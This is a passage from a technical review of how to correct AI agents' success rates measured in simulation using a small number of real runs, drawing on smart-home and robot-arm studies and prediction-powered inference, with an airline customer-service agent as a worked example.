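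If the evidence for a trial was missing or unfit, they recorded an abstention. Abstentions don't enter the two formulas, but testers have to report how many there were. Suppose an airline's simulation passes 100 scenarios and the airline can establish the real outcome of 70, of which seven failed. The measured false clearance risk is 10 per cent, but the true share of failures among all 100 could be anything from 7 to 37 per cent, depending on the other 30. A tester who left those 30 out of the report could make the simulation look far more reliable than it is, especially if the cases that are hard to observe tend to fail more often.

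Comparing results also requires the agent to do the same thing in both settings. In one live test, an agent built on a small open model took the intended action in 23 of 32 trials, did something else in six and did nothing in three. The researchers had required the intended action in at least 80 per cent of trials, so they reported no failure rate for this agent. A second agent took the intended action in all 32 trials, and the camera showed 12 false clearances. In the simulators, replacing the first agent's model and the service that ran it raised its rate of intended actions to 100 per cent.

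### Forecasting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances. They grouped the calibration trials by condition for success, by whether the command switched the light on or off, and by how the command reached it. If k of the n simulated passes in a group failed in reality, they estimated the risk as

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

so ten passes without a failure give a risk of 4.5 per cent, not zero. They fixed these estimates, called the risk profile, before testing them on a door sensor that switches on a lamp. They had already run this arrangement with the home's real software and virtual devices, but not with physical ones.

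The test covered 132 trials in 11 sessions. The researchers compared the forecasts by Brier score, where a lower score is better. The score is the average of (forecast risk − outcome)², with the outcome set to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

| Forecast | First three sessions | Next eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Risk by how the command reached the light | 0.162 | 0.200 |
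| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Usual delay of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The risk profile beat the forecast in the second row in all 11 sessions. That is a modest standard, since a forecaster who predicted the true average failure rate for every trial would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. The simple table of delays beat the risk profile in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that such a table works best under stable conditions and the risk profile when conditions change.

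The passes in this test came from the home's software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The 11 sessions therefore show that one can predict which of those passes will fail with physical devices, but they are only indirect evidence about passes in a full simulation.

Fixing the forecasts beforehand kept the researchers from adjusting them to the outcomes, but it didn't make the sessions independent. The last eight sessions took place in one home on one day, and six of them produced the same sequence of 12 results. Eight wins in a row have a probability of 1 in 256 if each session is like a separate coin toss. If the six identical sessions count as one, only three sessions remain, and the probability of winning all three is 1 in 8.

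### Repeated runs at one site

The airline faces the same problem if it collects 400 real conversations over ten days. Failures probably cluster on days when the reservation system is slow, so 40 conversations from one day say less than 40 from different days. With m conversations per day, and a share ρ of the variation in results due to differences between days, n conversations are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

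independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 400 conversations are worth about 82, and the margin of error on a 50 per cent failure rate grows from 5 points to about 11. The tester can allow for this without knowing ρ by drawing whole days at random, with repeats, many times and seeing how much the result changes. With only ten days, even that gives a rough interval.

More days at one airline still don't show how much airlines differ. Zhan and colleagues make the same point about homes, and their results at two further sites illustrate it. In the first home, every report of completion had been a false clearance. They then ran 200 more trials on different equipment in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. At the new sites, the equipment that switched the lamps reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras there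 couldn't time events within a second, so the tests of brief failures ended in abstentions. They didn't try the risk profile at either site, so the evidence for its forecasts comes from a single home.

Adding a second simulator did not substitute for testing at more sites. Zhan and colleagues compared 160 stored real outcomes from the first home with the results of another smart-home simulator, S5-HES. The two simulators agreed whenever both could give a result, and both passed commands that had failed on camera in the real home. S5-HES had 21 false clearances in 120 passes, and SimuHome had 30 in 160. The slightly lower rate for S5-HES is due entirely to the 40 trials with the shortest delay, on which it had to abstain because it advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

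### A paired check for the airline

The airline could fit the simulation to logs from January to March, then draw its scenarios from April's logs. Before any real run, it would write down the scenarios, the agent's exact configuration, the condition for success, the forecast failure rate and the reasons for excluding a run. Employees could then play the customers, using real bookings that the airline refunds afterwards, and the simulation would start from a copy of the same records.

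An agent's message that it has moved a passenger is poor evidence that it did. The seat map or the payment provider's ledger would be better, provided someone first makes ten valid changes and ten deliberately invalid attempts by hand and confirms that the two can be distinguished in the record. If 300 runs that passed in simulation are then repeated for real and none fails, the risk of false clearance (a simulated pass that fails in reality) is probably below 1 per cent for similar scenarios, as long as the runs are close to independent. Thirty runs on each of ten ordinary days would be closer to independent than 300 on one quiet afternoon. Because employees stand in for customers, this check tests the simulated tools and records more thoroughly than the simulated users.

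## Correcting simulated results with a small number of real runs

If real runs show that a simulation's success rate is 18 points too high, the airline can keep using the simulation and subtract the error from later results, provided it measured the error for the same agent and the same kind of customers. Because real runs are expensive, some papers also propose cruder downward adjustments, the simplest of which needs no real runs.

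### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose the simplest correction, which is to multiply the failure rate in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, and take p × n as the likely rate in deployment. If the agent fails in 2 per cent of simulated conversations and the tester chooses a factor of 3, the airline should plan for 6 per cent. Reid and colleagues advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but they give no numbers and no rule for choosing the factor.

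In OpenAI's largest forecast error, a behaviour was about 21 times as common as forecast, so a correction factor might have to be that large. But multiplying a simulated failure rate of 10 per cent by 21 gives 210 per cent, which is impossible.

The right factor can also be below 1. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, it would have been about 0.69 on the hardest tasks and about 1.5 on moderately difficult ones. Each figure is based on just three tasks. But if the pattern is real, a factor that suits one mix of tasks will be wrong for another.

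When the simulation shows no failures, multiplying its failure rate by a correction factor still gives zero, so the tester can multiply an upper bound instead. After 300 simulated runs without a failure, the simulated failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, and a factor of 3 raises that bound to 3 per cent. But after 30,000 clean runs the uncorrected bound falls to 0.01 per cent, although the simulation is no more faithful than before. If it never produces the time-outs that cause real failures, more runs only make the corrected figure more misleading. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of failures as proof of safety. They would rather look for rare failures by using hostile inputs and deliberate faults than by repeating ordinary runs.

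### Multiplying three validities

Caban, writing in August 2026, proposes a discount for a whole test:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the test's tasks match the tasks that matter, V₂ measures how well simulated results match real ones, and V₃ measures how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If half the airline's test tasks concern baggage and half concern flight changes, but the real proportions are 80 and 20 per cent, the two distributions differ by 0.30 and V₁ is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. With V₂ at 0.80 and V₃ at 0.75, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban would want independent validation before basing an important decision on a test that scores 0.50 or less, and would redesign one that scores 0.30 or less.

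The example is a useful warning that three moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one, but it doesn't provide a corrected success rate. A value of 0.42 doesn't mean that an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in simulation will succeed 34 per cent of the time in reality, or even that the simulated rate is too high. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the three weaknesses are independent.

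The bound can also be close to zero when the simulation is perfect. Caban defines V₂ as an intraclass correlation, which compares how much results differ between tasks with how much the simulated and real results for each task disagree. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, both in simulation and in reality. The simulated success rate is exactly right, but V₂ and the bound are close to zero because the tasks don't differ in difficulty.

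The factors are also hard to measure. Caban could not calculate the total for any of five published benchmark configurations. Three of the four benchmarks use a fixed program as the grader, so there is no second grader whose agreement could supply V₃. Nobody has published a comparison between graders for the fourth. Caban took his V₁ of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks from the airline tasks, where agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent.

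To estimate V₂, he asks for at least 50 tasks run with both simulated and real users. A tester can use those paired runs to correct the success rate directly.

### Adding the average error back

The method is called prediction-powered inference, and statisticians introduced it in 2023 to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. In one early application, people classified a small number of galaxy images and a program classified many more. Comparing their answers on the images both had classified showed how far to correct the program's total.

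For the airline, simulated runs are the predictions and real runs are the measurements. The tester runs n scenarios both ways and N further scenarios only in simulation. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimated real success rate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average result fⱼ of the further simulated runs. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between the real result Yᵢ and the simulated result fᵢ in the paired runs. If the simulation makes the agent look 18 points too good, it does so in both sets on average, and the error cancels. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. The variance of the estimate is

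variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

A simulation with unpredictable errors therefore gives a less certain estimate but not a biased one.

Suppose the airline has 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs, and the agent succeeds in 60 per cent of the real runs in those pairs. The table compares two possible simulations.

| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass only in simulation (false clearances) | 10 | 3 |
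| Pairs that pass only in reality | 1 | 1 |
| Success in the 1,000 further simulated runs | 80% | 64% |
| Average correction | −18 points | −4 points |
| Corrected success rate | 62% | 60% |
| Margin of error | 12 points | 8 points |
| Number of real runs with the same precision | 61 | 133 |

With simulation A, the real result minus the simulated one is −1 in ten pairs, +1 in one pair and 0 in the other 39. The average difference is −9/50, or −18 points, and the variance is 11/50 − 0.18², or about 0.188. Dividing this by 50 and adding 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 for the further runs gives a total variance of about 0.0039. The 50 real runs alone have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.0048 and a margin of about 14 points. The airline would need about 61 real runs to reach 0.0039 without a simulation, so simulation A saved it only about 11 real runs.

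More simulated runs would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the estimate from A's 50 pairs would be only as precise as one from 64 real runs. For a margin of error of 5 points, the airline would need about 370 real runs without a simulation. With 10,000 simulated runs, it would need about 300 pairs if it used simulation A, or 125 if it used B.

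### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The previous section described a simulation in which the agent passed 80 of 100 scenarios, the same number as in reality, but failed a different 20. The simulation's average needs no correction. But correcting it with 50 pairs of simulated and real runs would give an estimate only as precise as the average of about 20 real runs, because the differences between simulated and real results vary more than the real results do. The airline would do better to ignore the simulation and average the 50 real runs.

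A later version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as

estimate = average of Yᵢ + λ × (average of fⱼ − average of fᵢ)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on how well the simulated results predict the real ones. For simulation A, the variance formula for yes/no results in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a best weight of about 0.62. With that weight, the corrected rate is 61 per cent, and the pairs are about as informative as 70 real runs.

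In practice the tester has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats real runs alone only if the correlation between predicted and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for ten. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but simulation A's correlation of 0.55 is well above both.

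The agent's own randomness can make even a perfect simulation look unhelpful. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the scenarios and 30 per cent on the other half, and the simulation reproduces these chances exactly. If the tester runs each scenario once in simulation, 50 pairs are worth only about 38 real runs under the original formula, because two runs of the same scenario often differ by luck. If the tester instead averages 20 simulated runs of every scenario, the figure rises to about 74 without any more real runs.

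### Savings in robot trials

In October 2025, Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to tests of a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a virtual copy of each from a photograph. The robot tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. They tested one control program trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and another based on π₀, a general-purpose robot model, with extra training on seven objects.

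The researchers used 60 pairs and up to 2,100 more simulated trials in each analysis. They repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of pairs and asked how many real trials alone would give an equally narrow range.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
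| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last test, the robot scored 0.98 on average in reality and 0.93 in simulation. The error is small, but the robot did so well that the real scores had almost no variation for the simulation to predict.

The same problem arises with an agent that rarely fails. If it fails in 2 per cent of runs in both simulation and reality, the original formula improves the estimate only if the simulation correctly predicts more than half of the individual real failures. If the simulation predicts the wrong failures, the formula makes the estimate worse, even though the overall failure rate is right.

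The variance formula suggests that 60 pairs were worth slightly more than 100 real trials for the tomato program, a larger saving than Badithela and colleagues report. They used stricter ranges that hold for any number of trials, whereas the formula's usual margin of error is an approximation for large samples. Martinon and colleagues recommend the approximation only for 50 or more real results, and a resampling method for fewer. The airline figures of 61 and 133 are somewhat optimistic because 50 pairs only just meet that minimum.

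### Which scenarios to run for real

The correction is reliable only if the tester draws both the paired scenarios and the simulation-only ones at random from those that occur in deployment. Suppose the simulated success rate is 5 points too high for baggage questions and 35 points too high for flight changes. If four in five customers ask about baggage and the rest ask about flight changes, the right correction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 11 points. If the airline's staff run only baggage questions for real because they are easier, they will subtract 5 points instead of 11.

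The tester may run a larger share of flight changes than occurs in real use, as long as she weights them by their true share when averaging. This helps when the simulation is less reliable for some kinds of request than for others. Martinon and colleagues also describe choosing cases with probability proportional to the uncertainty of the prediction, then correcting for those probabilities.

The robot experiments met the condition only approximately. Badithela and colleagues treated their 120 objects as the target population, but they ran the further simulated trials on similar objects from a public library because no large collection of real objects with matching virtual copies existed. In the test with four starting positions, π₀ scored 0.82 in simulation on the researchers' own objects and 0.77 on the library's. The original formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the average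 real score was 0.825. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the library's objects may also have been harder. The airline would make a similar mistake if it took its 50 pairs from April's customers and its 1,000 further runs from invented ones.

The tester also can't fit the simulation to the pairs that supply the correction, just as she can't fit it to the pairs used in a calibration check. If she adjusts simulation A until it agrees with all 50 real results, the rectifier becomes zero and the formula gives a remaining error of zero, although the simulation may still be wrong elsewhere.

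### Uses with language models

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to another robot simulation. Martinon and colleagues provide software that combines a language model's grades of agents' transcripts with a smaller number of expert grades. This is among the closest uses with language models, none of which corrects a simulated workplace. In their tests on artificial data, 500 expert grades and 1,000 model grades were together as informative as about 1,100 expert grades when the model's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.9, and no more informative than the original 500 when the correlation was 0.1. For the airline, this method would correct for a grader that overlooks forbidden refunds, but not for a simulated customer who never asks for one.

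*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the method for studies in which language models stand in for human participants. A small human sample shows how wrong the models' answers are, and the correction is valid even if the models are inaccurate.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, consider a harder problem, in which nobody has yet tried the new version on people. They study A/B tests, which show two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. On an archive of such tests from the website Upworthy, a language model's raw answers recovered only 39 per cent of the effect measured in people. Calibration closed the gap by using human data to learn what human response usually goes with a given simulated response, then converting the simulated responses accordingly.

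This conversion needs two assumptions that the paired correction doesn't. The simulated response must capture everything about the new version that affects people, and its relationship to human responses must be the same in the new test as in the old data. Suppose 90 per cent of the old agent's simulated passes are also real passes, but only 75 per cent of the new agent's are, because real customers find its messages confusing and simulated ones don't. If the airline uses the old figure to convert the new agent's results, it will overrate that agent. Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally verify the result for a new version without human data.

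None of these works uses paired real runs to correct a language-model agent's success rate in a simulated workplace. A first attempt could use data from Zhou and colleagues, who had people and simulated customers attempt the same 165 retail and airline tasks. Robot researchers often lack paired runs too. Li and colleagues surveyed programs that control robots and other equipment and found that most results for agents that write robot code come from simulation alone. They ask authors to state how many paired real trials they ran.

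### Getting real runs in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing that gradually increase exposure to harm. They advise finding out why one stage's results contradict the previous stage's before continuing. The stages also differ in what they can correct.

| Stage | What is real, besides the agent | What the airline can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulations | Nothing | Nothing yet, though failures may suggest what to test next |
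| Isolated testing under realistic conditions | Possibly the airline's own software, on copied records | Invented tool replies |
| Small pilot with extra supervision | Customers, tools and records | Success rate with supervision |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Everything | Success rate in normal use, including changes over time |

If employees play the customers, as in the paired check described earlier, their runs belong between the second and third stages. These runs can correct errors in the simulated tools, but not errors caused by differences between employees and paying customers.

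If the airline receives 200 conversations a day and sends a random tenth of them to the new agent in a pilot deployment, it has 300 real runs after 15 days. It can pair each real run with a simulated one by recreating the customer's request and booking records as they stood at the start of the conversation and running the agent again. It has to prepare the unpaired simulated scenarios in the same way. The two sets aren't comparable if the paired scenarios include details that customers revealed only when the new agent asked, while the unpaired ones come from the old agent's logs. The pairs also don't represent the deployment if the pilot accepts only simple requests or volunteers.

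Closer supervision also distorts the results. Reid and colleagues mention in a footnote that it can hide coordination problems that appear once people are less involved. Suppose the agent attempts a wrong action in 6 per cent of conversations. In the pilot, a supervisor reviews every action and stops two-thirds of the wrong ones, so customers see failures in 2 per cent of conversations. In full deployment, the supervisor reviews one action in ten and the rate rises to 5.6 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed. A simulation corrected to match the 2 per cent would forecast the combined performance of the agent and a supervisor who reviews every action.

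The airline can reduce this distortion by recording and scoring what the agent tried to do before anyone intervened. The record still doesn't show what would have happened next. The customer might have noticed the mistake and objected, or the agent might have made it worse. The airline can therefore gradually reduce supervision of low-risk actions, such as sending a copy of a receipt, and see whether the failure rate changes, while people continue to approve refunds.

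### When to calibrate again

The airline has to maintain both the fitted simulation and the correction, and a change may affect only one of them. A new language model in the agent doesn't alter how often the reservation system times out or what customers ask for, so those settings can stay. But the correction measured with the old model may no longer apply. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, the real score was 6 points above the simulated one for the tomato program but less than 1 point above it for π₀ with four starting positions. With only three of those positions, the difference for π₀ rose to 5 points and the correlation disappeared. If a correction can change that much when one starting position is left out, the airline shouldn't assume it still holds for a new model. The same applies to a reworded prompt, though a small new set of pairs may be enough to check the correction in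 that case.

If the airline changes a tool, it needs to update that part of the simulation and collect new pairs for conversations that use the tool. If only the mix of customer requests changes, it may not need any new real runs. In the earlier example, the simulated score was 5 points too high on baggage questions and 35 points too high on flight changes. If half of all customers now ask about flight changes, the overall correction grows from 11 to 20 points. But if customers learn to phrase their requests differently, the 5-point and 35-point corrections may be out of date.

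If the airline replaces the model that plays the simulated customer, the real results remain valid as long as the agent and the deployment are the same. The airline only needs to rerun the simulated half of each pair and calculate a new correction.

Unannounced changes are harder to catch. The airline could collect 50 new pairs each month and compare their average difference with the previous month's. With errors as variable as simulation A's, one comparison could reliably detect a change in the correction of about 17 points or more, and with simulation B's, about 11 points or more. Smaller changes take several months of pairs to detect, so the airline should also monitor what it can measure directly across all conversations, such as the time-out rate and the share of each kind of request.
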